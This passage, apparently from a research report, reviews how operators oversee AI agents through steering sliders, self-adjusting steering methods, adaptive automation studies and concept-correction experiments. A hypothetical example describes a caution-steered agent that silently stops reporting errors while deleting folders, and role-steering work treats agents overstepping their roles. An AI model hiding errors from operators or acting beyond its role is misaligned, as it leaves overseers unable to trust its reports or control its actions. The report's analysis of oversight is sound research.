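Most of the change on Qwen2.5-7B came from the format that tells an agent to write out a thought, an action and an observation in turn. Adding descriptions of the tools, or real exchanges with them, made little difference. A developer could therefore get a better estimate by tuning the slider on single answers in the agent's format, but would still need to check it in full runs.

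Some controls transfer more easily. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes a direction for calling tools that still worked on new tasks and interfaces, including τ²-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn customer service tasks. The researchers reset the direction's strength for some new domains, but on τ²-Bench they used fixed multiples of the original vector.

The timing of a change may matter as much as its size. The autonomy control had no detectable effect when Yap applied it only while the model was writing, and not while it read its instructions. In the refusal tests on Qwen2.5-7B, steering only up to the first tool result produced 88% of the effect, and steering only afterward produced none. Models may decide unusually early whether to refuse, so a caution control might work differently. But the operator in the invented example raised the slider after the agent had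 deleted something, and a change that late might do little until the agent starts a new task.

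## When the automation decides which controls are active

An ordinary steering vector keeps the same strength until the operator moves the slider. Some newer methods, including one that Heyman and Vandeputte trained to imitate a prompt, adjust the strength while the model works, so the amount of steering can change while nobody touches the slider. No experiment appears to have tested how operators cope with this. But engineers proposed self-adjusting machines in the 1980s, and researchers have since compared them with machines that people adjust by hand.

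### Who or what starts the change

In adaptive automation, the system changes its own level or mode of operation, while in adaptable automation the person does. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) sort adaptive systems by what they change and by what triggers the change. In most experiments, the change is that the machine takes over a task or gives it back. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list the main triggers, which designers can also combine:

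- **Events.** An aircraft might turn on all its defences when it begins an attack run. Designers have to foresee such events, and the trigger ignores how well the person is coping.
- **Performance.** The system steps in when the person's score falls below a threshold.
- **Physiology.** The system estimates workload from signals such as heart rate or brain activity.
- **A model of the operator.** The system predicts when the person will be overloaded.

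Designers also have to decide who has the authority to make the change. As *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* points out, the person and the computer can share this authority, with one suggesting a change and the other approving it.

### What the experiments found

Parasuraman and colleagues tested a performance trigger on 16 people in a five-minute simulated reconnaissance mission. Each person identified targets from a drone, guided a ground vehicle past obstacles, answered radio calls and watched a map for icons that moved. In the static condition, a target-recognition program took over the drone task halfway through. In the adaptive condition, it took over at that point only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the map changes by then. A message announced the takeover.

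| Condition | Map changes noticed after halfway | Awareness questions answered correctly after halfway | Workload rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 22.6% | 29.7% | 42.5 |
| Static | 42.9% | 58.2% | 32.5 |
| Adaptive | 57.8% | 65.6% | 23.8 |

The adaptive condition beat the static one on map changes and workload, though not significantly on awareness. This is weak evidence that help works best when it goes only to people who need it, because nearly everyone needed it. The program took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, and excluding the people it had skipped did not change the statistical results. Participants therefore got almost the same help at the same moment in both conditions, so the difference in results is hard to explain.

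Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, compared adaptive and adaptable automation in two experiments, analysing 36 students in each. The students kept a drifting circle on target with a joystick, managed fuel tanks and watched gauges for faults. In the first experiment, a computer recorded brain activity from the scalp and calculated an engagement index every two seconds:

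engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

The three terms are the signal's strength in three frequency bands. The computer switched the joystick task between manual and automatic to keep the index steady. In the second experiment, students pressed a button to automate the task for ten seconds. Half of the students in each experiment had no influence on the switching and got another student's schedule instead.

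Students with the button rated their workload at 73.5 out of 100, compared with 58.6 for those whose brain activity controlled the switching. But students on borrowed schedules rated theirs at 63.3 and 60.5, so the lower workload probably came from not having to decide when to switch, rather than from the timing of the switches. The students with the button also managed their fuel worse than those who got the same schedule without a button. Most of them kept the joystick task automated only about 7% of the time.

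*Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) also found little sign that the timing of automation changes matters. People performed about equally well whether the level of automation changed with their performance or just with elapsed time.

The evidence on awareness is less clear. Bailey and colleagues' manuscript reports no significant difference between the brain-controlled and button groups in performance or awareness, but the published version reports that the brain-controlled group was more aware of the gauges. The two groups came from separate experiments, which weakens any comparison. The awareness test also covered gauge readings rather than what the automation was doing, so it didn't measure mode awareness.

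A study of 24 US Army aviators came closer. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, gave them four tasks at once and used a model to estimate their workload from the tasks in progress. With forced switching, the system automated a task or handed it back without asking. With voluntary switching, it changed the colour of a switch to suggest this, and the aviator decided. The simulation sometimes froze and asked questions, and one of the comprehension questions was which tasks the system had automated in the previous round. These are the average comprehension scores, where 1 is perfect:

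| Display | Forced switching | Voluntary switching |
|---|---|---|
| Switches only | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Switches and a panel showing estimated workload and thresholds | 0.57 | 0.82 |

This suggests that people lose track of changes they didn't make, although an aviator who ignores suggestions also has fewer changes to remember. But aviators answered simpler questions about the current state of the displays somewhat better with forced switching.

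Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the extra panel raised workload, and they recommend hiding it by default, but most of the averages they report suggest the opposite. With the panel, aviators multitasked more efficiently (0.76 and 0.83, against 0.62 and 0.64 without it), their pupils were less dilated, and they rated their workload about the same. It would be unwise to hide a display based on this study, though this problem doesn't affect its finding about voluntary switching.

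### A control that changes strength

All of these systems switched a whole task. The closest precedent for a steering coefficient is the steering gain in cars, which sets how far the front wheels turn for a given turn of the steering wheel. At a ratio of 25:1, turning the steering wheel 25 degrees turns the front wheels one degree, and at 12.5:1 it turns them two. In *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* (Melman, Weijerman and colleagues, 2022), 24 people drove a simulator in which either the car or the driver switched between these ratios. A coloured dashboard showed the current setting, and when drivers did the switching, arrows advised them when to switch.

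On curves, drivers kept to their lane better and reported less effort when the car switched settings for them. Some drivers who switched settings themselves had the wrong one part of the time, and all of them had to think about when to switch. During overtaking, automatic switching didn't reduce effort, perhaps because the car switched mid-manoeuvre.

The drivers tried four systems, including two fixed ratios. Twelve ranked automatic switching first, but ten ranked it third or last. When asked to choose, 13 preferred to change the setting themselves. Melman and colleagues suspect that some drivers did not understand why the car had switched, but they didn't test this. They also cite an experiment in which automatic changes increased workload because people found the triggers confusing or inappropriate.

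In the meta-analysis *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson (2025) found that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. However, switching in response to performance can damage trust and narrow people's attention if it is opaque or badly timed. People seem to trust these systems more appropriately when they can see why a change happened and quickly override it.

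A self-adjusting system spares its operator from deciding when to change a setting, but it also introduces indirect mode changes like those that surprised pilots. The operator may not notice this drawback while everything works. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises an earlier meta-analysis that found a similar pattern for automation in general. As machines did more of the work, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people became less aware of the situation and worse at taking over after a failure.

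### Steering methods that adjust themselves

A fixed steering vector that strengthens refusal of harmful requests also acts on harmless ones, so the model may refuse those too. Three kinds of steering address this by using the model's own activations to determine when or how strongly to steer.

**Conditional steering** turns a control on or off:

h′ = h + gαv

Here g is 1 when a detector fires and 0 otherwise. In the original version, called CAST, developers compare activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction that can be used to detect harmful requests. The model gets the full push toward refusal only when a request matches that direction.

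**Contextual steering** computes a new strength for every token and layer. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, use the formula

h′ = h + (c · h + b)v

where training sets c and b from as few as ten example answers. The formula has no α, so the operator chooses a concept but not a strength. The computed strength can even change sign within one answer. In one demonstration, a model made one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative, and copied a third unchanged.

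Across 11 tasks on a Qwen model, contextual steering raised the average success rate to 86.5%, from 65.1% with a fixed strength. Averaged over four models, success at step-by-step mathematics rose from 42% to 76%. Contextual steering was about as good as fixed-strength steering at shifting the sentiment of a text and slightly worse at making the vocabulary more pompous, so a slider for tone may gain little from it.

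The label on such a control names a concept direction, but much of the control's effect can come from the learned rule that sets its strength, which the label doesn't describe. Hsu and colleagues replaced the concept's direction with a random one and trained only this rule. On the Qwen model, this succeeded 72.4% of the time, better than the real direction at a fixed strength. On the other three models, it did worse than the real direction at a fixed strength, but still far better than a random direction at a fixed strength. The researchers argue that real concept directions keep the method interpretable because they also detect the concept reliably, but an operator who knows what the control pushes toward still can't tell from that when it will push.

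**Dynamic role steering** is for teams of agents with different jobs, such as programmer and code reviewer. A reviewer may start rewriting the code instead of commenting on it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, counter this with a vector for each role, which they get by comparing activations with and without the role's instructions. A linear probe estimates the probability p that the agent is overstepping its role, and the control adds

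h′ = h + αpv

In a simulated software company whose agents all ran on a small Qwen model, the share of tasks in which an agent overstepped its role fell from 42.7% to 7.8%. In one example, the probability began to rise before a code reviewer wrote anything outside its role, so the control could act early.

An interface for each method would need to show different things:

| Method | What the operator sets | What the system decides | What a display would have to show |
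|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | The strength when the control is on | Whether it is on for this input | Whether it is on, and what the detector responded to |
| Contextual | The concept | The strength and sign at every token and layer | Which parts of the output the control pushed, how hard and in which direction |
| Dynamic role | The role and the maximum strength | How much of the maximum to apply at each token | For each agent, the strength applied and the estimated probability of overstepping |

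In the published systems, developers rather than operators choose these settings, so the second column describes what a slider or menu could offer.

### A slider that stays at 5

Suppose the caution slider from the opening example uses the role-steering formula, with a detector that estimates the probability p that the agent will act carelessly. The operator sets α to 5 and leaves it there. If v has length 1, the strength applied is 5p. The table compares this control with a fixed vector and with a conditional control that turns on when p reaches 0.5.

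| What the agent is doing | p | Slider | Fixed strength | Conditional strength | Scaled strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a log | 0.04 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Editing a test | 0.48 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Editing a settings file | 0.52 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Deleting a folder | 0.90 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

Suppose also that the agent stops reporting errors whenever the strength is 3 or higher. With a fixed strength of 5, it never reports any, which the operator may eventually find suspicious. With the scaled control, it reports errors while reading logs and editing files, but stops reporting them when it starts deleting folders. Because the agent was reporting errors a minute earlier, the operator has good reason to conclude that there are no new ones.

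The Qwen disclaimer slider passed the fourth step of the five-step test from the cockpit research because its position distinguished one state from another. The scaled caution slider fails that step because it shows 5 in every row, so even an operator who knows the formula can't tell from it whether the agent will report the next error.

Displaying the applied strength would fix part of this. But the strength changes with every token, too fast for anyone to follow, so the display would have to summarise it, perhaps by showing the highest value during each action. A low value would also be ambiguous, because either the agent is being careful or the detector has missed something careless. The operator would still have to look at what the agent did to tell which.

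### How far the older findings carry over

The workload findings apply least to steering controls. In the experiments, the machine took over a task the person would otherwise have done, often in response to the person's own state. A steering control responds to the agent's state and changes how the agent tends to behave, so it doesn't relieve the operator of a task in the same way. The students with the button and the drivers had a setting they could sensibly manage, but nobody could choose a steering strength by hand for every token. The realistic alternative to a self-adjusting control is therefore a fixed strength.

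The finding that people lose track of changes they didn't make is more likely to apply to operators steering AI agents. The aviators missed changes in whole tasks even though they could see them on the screen. Changes in an agent's steering strength are smaller and faster than that, and they are normally invisible. Operators also can't feel them, as drivers could feel a new steering ratio in their hands.

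A control that reliably keeps a code reviewer from rewriting code makes that agent more predictable in the behaviour the detector tracks, and an operator may not care about the control's strength as long as the agent behaves as expected. But it doesn't help with side effects, which can now come and go with the strength, or with cases the detector gets wrong.

Whether the extra complexity is worthwhile depends on how much better the self-adjusting control works. Yang and colleagues compared the alternatives in two simulated companies:

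| Control | Tasks with overstepping, company 1 | Quality score, company 1 | Tasks with overstepping, company 2 | Quality score, company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 0.755 | 25.3% | 0.685 |
| Fixed strength | 5.9% | 0.821 | 6.8% | 0.742 |
| On or off | 9.8% | 0.822 | 10.5% | 0.751 |
| Scaled by the detector | 7.8% | 0.838 | 7.8% | 0.761 |

The fixed strength prevented the most overstepping because it didn't depend on a detector, which sometimes missed cases. It also lowered the quality of the work by occasionally making agents write nonsense when they were already keeping to their roles. Even so, it improved quality at least three-quarters as much as the scaled control did. Hsu and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit from a similar method that scales the strength by a detector's probability, although their own contextual method did much better than a fixed strength. For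 a control like the caution slider, a developer could therefore start with a fixed strength and let the system vary it only if tests on the agent's real work show a large enough gain to justify the operator no longer being able to read the strength from the slider.

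## What people do when they can correct a model's concepts

The controls in a concept bottleneck model ought to be the easiest internal controls to understand, because users can read the values they change. Researchers have tested this kind of control with several hundred people, but on single decisions, such as whether an email is a scam, rather than on jobs with many steps.

### Seeing concepts and changing them

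Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged whether photographs showed Savannah sparrows or Le Conte's sparrows. Each person judged ten items and never learned whether their answers were right. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two.

| Condition | What the participant got | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
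|---|---|---|---|
| No support | Only the email or photograph | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | The model's answer as well | 81% | 79% |
| Concepts shown | The answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Concepts editable | The same, and a click changed a concept | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three groups with AI support did significantly better than the group without it, but they did not differ significantly from each other. For birds, only the two groups that saw concepts beat the unsupported group, and neither clearly beat the label-only group. The model alone would have scored 80% on these items, so even the best groups were only slightly more accurate than someone who always copied it.

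The last two rows are the fairest test of the control itself, because those groups differed only in whether people could click to edit the concepts. Being able to edit them added at most one percentage point to what people achieved by just seeing them.

The comparison with unsupported people is less reliable for birds than for emails. Of the 196 people who failed an attention check in the bird experiment, 130 were in the unsupported group. Excluding them probably left that group with unusually attentive people, which would make the AI look less helpful than it was. The researchers also assigned the last 151 participants to whichever groups were short of people, though the results held for the 400 they had assigned at random.

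### Who made corrections

People who could edit the concepts made an average of 6.9 changes over ten emails and 9.6 over ten birds, out of 60 concept values in each set. They were more likely to change a wrong concept than a right one. For emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and for birds, 33% and 5%.

Most wrong concepts therefore stayed wrong, partly because about a third of the people who had the control never used it (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for birds). Even those who used it at least once corrected only about a third of the wrong email concepts and half of the wrong bird concepts.

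The email figures are hard to interpret because people can reasonably disagree about whether an email has, say, an "operational tone". When two of the researchers labelled the concepts in the study's emails by hand, they agreed on only 74% of them, compared with 90% for the birds, so some of the changes to "right" concepts may have been sensible.

Correcting concepts was associated with more accurate answers only for birds. Participants classified 88% of birds correctly when they had changed a concept and 79% when they hadn't. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Excluding people who never used the control raises the editable group's accuracy on birds from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79%.

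That last comparison favours the control, because it drops the least engaged people from one group but not from the label-only group, which presumably also included people who would never have clicked on anything. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection but argue that it can't explain the whole result, since leaving out the same kind of people made no comparable difference for emails.

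The paper's own tables weaken this argument. Leaving out the non-users raised the odds of a correct answer, relative to the unsupported group, by about 36% for birds and 24% for emails. Since the odds also rose for emails, much of the improvement for birds could come from the remaining participants being more diligent in general.

Comparing answers only among people who used the control at least once gives better evidence that the control helps. Their odds of classifying a bird correctly were nearly three times as high when they changed a concept as when they didn't, after allowing for differences between people and between photographs. This doesn't prove that the changes caused the better answers, because people may have changed concepts when they were looking more carefully or when the bird's features were obvious to them.

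### Confidence and trust

Being able to edit the concepts made little difference to people's confidence. For emails, confidence was about the same in all four groups. For birds, the only significant difference was between people who could edit the concepts, whose median confidence was 4 out of 6, and people with no support, whose median was 3. People said they were purely guessing on about one in ten birds without support and about one in twenty with editable concepts.

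Accuracy on birds also rose by ten points between those two groups, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified. Bogani and colleagues did not compare confidence in right and wrong answers, so their results don't show whether the control made people surer of their mistakes.

Trust in the model, measured with eight statements, did not differ overall between the three groups with AI support. When the researchers left out the non-users, ratings differed on one statement, that the system could do the task better than a novice. On a seven-point scale, people who had edited concepts gave this statement a median of 3.5 for emails and 4 for birds, compared with 4 and 5 in the label-only groups. The difference appeared in both experiments, so it is probably not due to chance. But people who already doubted the system may have been more likely to correct it.

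Seeing wrong concepts can also make people reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of birds that the model had classified correctly, the researchers counted how many of the displayed concepts were wrong. For people who could see the concepts but not change them, each extra wrong concept cut the odds of accepting the correct answer by about 28%. People who could edit the concepts showed no such drop. Perhaps fixing a concept and seeing the answer stay the same reassures people. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference between the groups was only just significant and neither group's trend was significant by itself.

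### Dermatologists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied two smaller groups with very different levels of expertise. Twelve clinicians with dermatology experience each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth. The model offered a diagnosis based on 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and each concept had a slider. The model was right about seven of the ten images. Half of the clinicians also got saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced each concept.

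In the other study, 104 people played 15 games of blackjack, 14 of them with a model that recommended moves. Half of the players had a model that chose the best move 98.9% of the time. The rest had one that chose the best move 81.3% of the time, because the researchers had trained it on cards whose aces and sevens looked different from those in the game. Only 52 of the players had sliders.

Many people again did not use the control. Seven of the 12 clinicians and 23 of the 52 players with sliders made at least one correction. The researchers used agreement with the model as a stand-in for trust and measured it in several ways. Furby (2025) describes both studies more fully in a doctoral thesis, *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration*, and explains that "overall" agreement counts a match with any answer the model gave for a case, before or after a correction.

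| The person's choice matched | Clinicians, cases with corrections | Clinicians, cases without | Players, moves with corrections | Players, moves without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's first answer | 65.6% | 81.8% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| Any answer the model gave | 78.1% | 81.8% | 86.7% | 77.1% |
| The model's answer after the last correction | 65.6% | – | 83.3% | – |

The results depend heavily on the choice of measure. In the first row, corrections were associated with less agreement among clinicians and no difference among players. In the second, they were associated with slightly less agreement among clinicians and clearly more among players.

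### Did corrections calibrate the clinicians' trust?

In a study by Furby and colleagues, clinicians agreed with the model's first answer 65.6% of the time when they made corrections, which is close to the model's accuracy of 70%. When they made none, they agreed 81.8% of the time, which the researchers interpret as too much trust.

A simpler explanation is that doubt may have led clinicians to correct concepts, rather than the other way round. The model gave its first answer before anyone touched a slider, and clinicians who already doubted that answer had the most reason to start making corrections. An experimenter could test this by asking for a diagnosis before and after the clinician uses the sliders, or by randomly choosing which cases have sliders.

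Calibrated trust also depends on the case at hand, so a clinician can lack it even when they agree with the model about as often as the model is right. Suppose a clinician agrees with the model on seven of the ten images, including all three that the model got wrong. The rate of agreement matches the model's accuracy, but the clinician has diagnosed only four images correctly.

A clinician who ignored the model would still agree with it fairly often. If a clinician is right 78% of the time, a model is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in about 61% of cases. The observed 65.6% is not much higher, so it could easily come from clinicians who ignored the model's answer on the cases where they used the sliders.

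The seven clinicians who made corrections were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who didn't. If corrections had calibrated their trust, their diagnoses should have improved, but with so few people, a real benefit might not have shown up. The drop in agreement is also uncertain, because it is based on 32 cases with corrections and the researchers tested for a difference in one direction only (p = 0.03).

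### Did corrections make players trust the model too much?

Furby and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the blackjack players, warning that corrections can lead to over-trust. Agreement was 86.7% on moves with corrections and 77.1% on moves without, but the players who made corrections were not significantly more accurate.

The 86.7% is hard to compare with the 77.1%, because each correction could produce a new answer and so another chance to match. On the model's first answer, agreement was practically the same with and without corrections. It rose to 83.3% by the last correction. Players may have come round to the model's advice, or they may have adjusted the sliders until the model recommended the move they already had in mind. In the second case, the model's agreement could falsely reassure them, since it would only reflect their own input. The study didn't record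 what players intended to do before they saw the model's advice, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

The half of the players who had the better model relied on it too little, at least by the standard of the strategy guide that the researchers used to define the best move. They agreed with its first answers only 80% of the time, although it was right 98.9% of the time.

The two models chose the right move 98.9% and 81.3% of the time. At one point, the paper mistakenly gives their accuracy as 99.8% and 96.4%, which are the shares of concepts they got right. Players initially agreed with the weaker model 74.3% of the time, only seven points below its accuracy in choosing moves. Compared with 96.4%, the same rate would suggest that players trusted the model far too little.

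The table of players' scores also seems to have two labels swapped. It gives 83.3% for players who made corrections and 84.7% for the others. But every subgroup of players who made corrections scored at least 83.4%, and the average for all 104 players is correct only if the labels are switched. The players who made corrections therefore probably did slightly better, though not significantly.

In blackjack, the clearest gain came from showing players concepts they couldn't change. Players who saw three concepts scored 91.0% with the better model and 81.4% with the weaker one, compared with 84.6% and 78.1% for those who saw only the recommended move. In the email and bird experiments, editing concepts also added little to seeing them.

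### Why a correct concept may not improve the answer

In both studies by Furby and colleagues, people's corrections usually made the concepts more accurate. The corrections improved the weaker blackjack model's answers, but otherwise they mostly failed to improve the model's answers and sometimes made them worse. Among clinicians without saliency maps, only 12 of 82 corrections changed the model's diagnosis.

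One reason is that a person and a model may weigh the same concepts differently. The invented sparrow model from earlier in this report gives a striped chest a weight of 3, a white throat 1 and a warm-coloured eyebrow −2. Suppose the user thinks the throat is the best clue, and would give it a weight of 3 and the chest 1. The photograph shows a Savannah sparrow, but the model has missed both its stripes and its white throat.

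| Concept values | Chest | Throat | Eyebrow | Probability of Savannah, model's weights | Probability of Savannah, user's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model predicted them | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 27% | 27% |
| After the user corrects the throat | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 48% | 85% |
| After the user also corrects the chest | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 93% | 93% |

A user corrects the model's concept of the bird's throat and expects the answer to change to Savannah sparrow, but the model still answers Le Conte's sparrow. Although the correction was right, the user may now conclude either that the control is broken or that the bird really is a Le Conte's. The second conclusion is worse, because checking the model's work has made the user more convinced of a wrong answer.

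A correction can even make a right answer wrong if two of the model's errors were cancelling out. Suppose another Savannah sparrow has a yellowish eyebrow and a white throat, and the model has missed both. With values of 0.9 for the chest, 0.2 for the throat and 0.1 for the eyebrow, it gives an 85% probability of Savannah. If the user correctly marks only the eyebrow as warm-coloured, the probability drops to 48% and the answer becomes wrong. Correcting the throat as well raises it to 67%.

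There is some evidence that the concepts people consider relevant differ from those most useful to a model. Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, built a bird classifier that can work from any subset of 28 concepts. When an algorithm picked the most informative concepts for each image, the classifier needed only six to reach its best accuracy, 76.1%. The researchers then asked 30 people which concepts were relevant to identifying the bird in each of 30 images.

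The model did worse with the concepts people chose than with the same number chosen at random. People often picked general features such as shape and bill length, which the algorithm seldom used. They rarely picked the colour of the nape or the underside of the tail, and some said they had trouble understanding such concepts. When several people saw the same image, their selections differed by an average of 9.6 concepts.

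The participants were not bird experts, and the test measured which concepts help the model, so people might have classified the birds well using the concepts they chose. The test also didn't ask them to correct any concepts. But if users tend to correct the concepts they find important, many of their corrections may go to concepts that have little effect on the model's output.

Furby and colleagues suggest that this mismatch is why better concepts didn't lead to better answers. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the participants' weights with the model's, and errors that cancel out could produce the same result. An interface could help by showing how much each concept counts toward the answer, or by previewing how a correction would affect it.

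Correcting cases one at a time also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the same problem will come back with the next photograph. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* makes this point about models that have learned shortcuts from biased data. Its remedy is to let an expert remove the unwanted concepts and then retrain the model.

### Following the model when it is wrong

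The items the model got wrong are the best test of overreliance. For emails, people who saw only the model's label got about 55% of these items right, and people who also saw the concepts got about 68% right. The group that could edit the concepts scored between the other two and did not differ significantly from either.

People without AI support did about as well on these emails as those who saw the concepts. The concept display therefore seems to have undone the harm from a misleading label without making people better at spotting the model's errors than they would have been alone.

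For birds, seeing the concepts did not protect people from the model's mistakes. We estimate from the overall scores in Bogani and colleagues that people without AI correctly identified roughly 70% of the birds that the model misclassified, while people who saw only the model's label got about 55% right and people who could see the concepts got about 50%. People who could edit the concepts got about 60%, or 65% if we leave out those who never edited any. Being able to edit the concepts may have reduced overreliance on the model, but people who could do so still did no better on these birds than people without AI.

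None of these differences for birds was statistically significant. Each participant saw only two photographs that the model got wrong, drawn from a pool of four, so one unusual photograph could change the result considerably. The experiments are much better at showing that AI support helps when the model is right than at measuring how much it hurts when the model is wrong.

The clinicians' results suggest the same thing but are even harder to interpret. The reported totals imply that they agreed with the model's first answer in about nine-tenths of the cases where it was right and about half of those where it was wrong. They may have made some of the shared mistakes because they relied too much on the model, and others because the image was difficult for both. No group diagnosed the same images unaided, so it isn't possible to tell how many mistakes had each cause.

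On this evidence, letting people correct a model's concepts doesn't eliminate overreliance or clearly make it worse. The largest effects came simply from having the model's answer, and many people who could have checked that answer by changing a concept didn't try.

### What people knew about the model's state

None of these studies measured mode awareness, which in a bottleneck model would mean knowing the concept values and what the model will answer if one of them changes. The researchers recorded people's answers, corrections, confidence and ratings, but never asked anyone to predict the result of a correction before making it.

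This question would have been hard to answer in the email and bird experiments, because the blue and grey boxes showed only whether the model had detected a concept, while its answer also depended on how strongly it had detected it. In the invented sparrow model, chest values of 0.1 and 0.45 would both appear as grey. If the throat is at 0.9 and the eyebrow at 0.2, the model answers Le Conte's when the chest is at 0.1 and Savannah when it is at 0.45, although the three boxes look the same in both cases.

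The instructions warned participants that the same combination of boxes could lead to different answers, but not which answer to expect. The display therefore fails the fourth step of the cockpit test, which checks for states that an operator can't tell apart. People who could click could get around this by trying a change and seeing what happened. An agent's operator may not be able to do that safely if the next action is to delete a folder.

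Furby and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about what people learned. Participants made fewer corrections over time when the model had predicted the concepts correctly, but in blackjack they kept making around two per move when it had made mistakes. The researchers think participants explored the model at first and then corrected it only where necessary, though they concede that some of the decline may have come from the novelty wearing off. People can also learn to spot a misread card without learning how it affects the recommended move.

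The researchers also report that participants who made corrections rated their understanding of the explanations and the explanations' consistency lower, which might be a sign of confusion. The clinicians' ratings barely support this. Those who made corrections rated their understanding at 3.67 out of 5, against 3.80 for the others, and both groups rated consistency at 3.00. Such ratings also would not identify the user in the sparrow example, who has a clear and consistent but wrong idea of how the model weighs its concepts.

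## Whether seeing and setting a model's internals makes people overconfident

The people who judged birds and emails were about equally trusting and confident whether or not they could change the model's concepts. But they chose between only two answers each time. Researchers have also let people see or change language models' internal state during conversation and writing, where there is far more to predict and it is harder to tell whether a prediction was right.

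Trust, a sense of control, confidence and accuracy are easy to confuse in these studies. A sense of control is a person's feeling that their actions determine what the system does. Confidence is how sure a person is of a particular judgement, and accuracy is how often those judgements are right. People are overconfident when their confidence exceeds their accuracy.

Suppose the operator with the caution slider changes the setting ten times. Each time, they predict how the agent's behavior will change and say how confident they are. They are 90% sure on average, but only six predictions come true, so they are overconfident by 30 percentage points. They may still feel fully in control, because the agent behaved differently after every change.

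### Seeing predicted traits

Karny and colleagues (2025) asked 80 people to design a chatbot companion for emotional support. Each person wrote a system prompt and guessed how strongly it would bring out eight pairs of opposite traits, such as honest and sycophantic. They then had ten minutes to chat with the chatbot and revise the prompt. Of the 80, 42 saw a circular chart of the traits predicted from the model's activations, and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

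Afterwards, people with the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for people without it (p = .042). They rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98. But they revised their prompts no more often than the others, their final chatbots had similar predicted traits, and they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

The difference in trust is weak evidence that the chart had any effect, because it was the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers. Three of those comparisons only checked whether the groups were alike at the start. If the other seven were independent and the chart had no effect, there would still be a 30% chance of at least one significant result.

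The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much their trust changed during the study. The reported tests imply that the group shown the chart already had higher trust before seeing it, by about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 at the end. Much of the final difference may therefore have come from who happened to be in each group.

If the chart did raise trust, the extra trust may have been justified. Someone who sees a low toxicity reading has reason to trust the chatbot more, provided the reading is right. But the readings were much more accurate for some traits than for others (R², the share of variation explained, ranged from 0.34 to 0.90). The study didn't measure how reliable each person's chatbot was, so it can't distinguish justified trust from overtrust.

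Karny and colleagues report no evidence that the chart helped people anticipate unintended behaviour. However, participants predicted the traits before they saw the chart, and afterwards they only rated their own ability to predict. The experiment found no gain in confidence, but it didn't test whether the chart made people's predictions more accurate.

The early predictions did show that people misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. On average, they expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the gauge indicated, and less sycophantic. This sounds like a strong case for showing people the model's internals, but there are three reasons for caution:

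- The comparison was with the gauge, not with anything the chatbot did. For sycophancy and hallucination, the gauge itself may have been wrong.
- The two scales don't obviously mean the same thing. A person who rates empathy at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 has gone four-fifths of the way from the midpoint to the empathetic end. The gauge might read 0.4 for the same prompt, because it compares the prompt with others written to be as empathetic as possible. The chatbot could still be very warm. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting the ratings may have made people's predictions look too extreme.
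- Some errors count twice. Expecting too much honesty and expecting too little sycophancy are the same mistake, because the two traits are opposite ends of one scale. Formal and casual are another such pair, as are funny and serious.

People's predictions also correlated with the gauge for all 15 traits, so they had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait, but they were worse at predicting how much.

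### When the display updates during a conversation

A larger experiment by the same team gives a more favourable result. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, gave 246 people a chatbot's system prompt and asked them to predict its behaviour, talk to it, and then judge how it had behaved. Some participants had no display, some had a fixed chart, and some had a chart that changed with every turn and a panel showing how the traits had drifted.

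Both displays improved people's predictions and judgements by 0.36 standard deviations and helped reduce overconfidence in their ability to predict. The updating display beat the fixed one by 0.32 standard deviations and was about as easy to use. The effects are modest, but they are evidence against the idea that seeing a model's internals generally makes people overconfident.

The gain in accuracy matters less if researchers score predictions against the gauge, because a participant can then do well by copying the chart. The gauge was better this time, with an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits. But as before, that figure compares the readings with the trait levels that the researchers had requested in system prompts. Three people checked some of those prompts by hand and placed them about one point from the requested level on a ten-point scale. This supports the gauge as a measure of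 the trait level requested in a prompt, which doesn't always match how the chatbot then behaves.

The participants also could only view the traits, not adjust them. An operator with a slider can additionally be wrong about what will happen when they move it.

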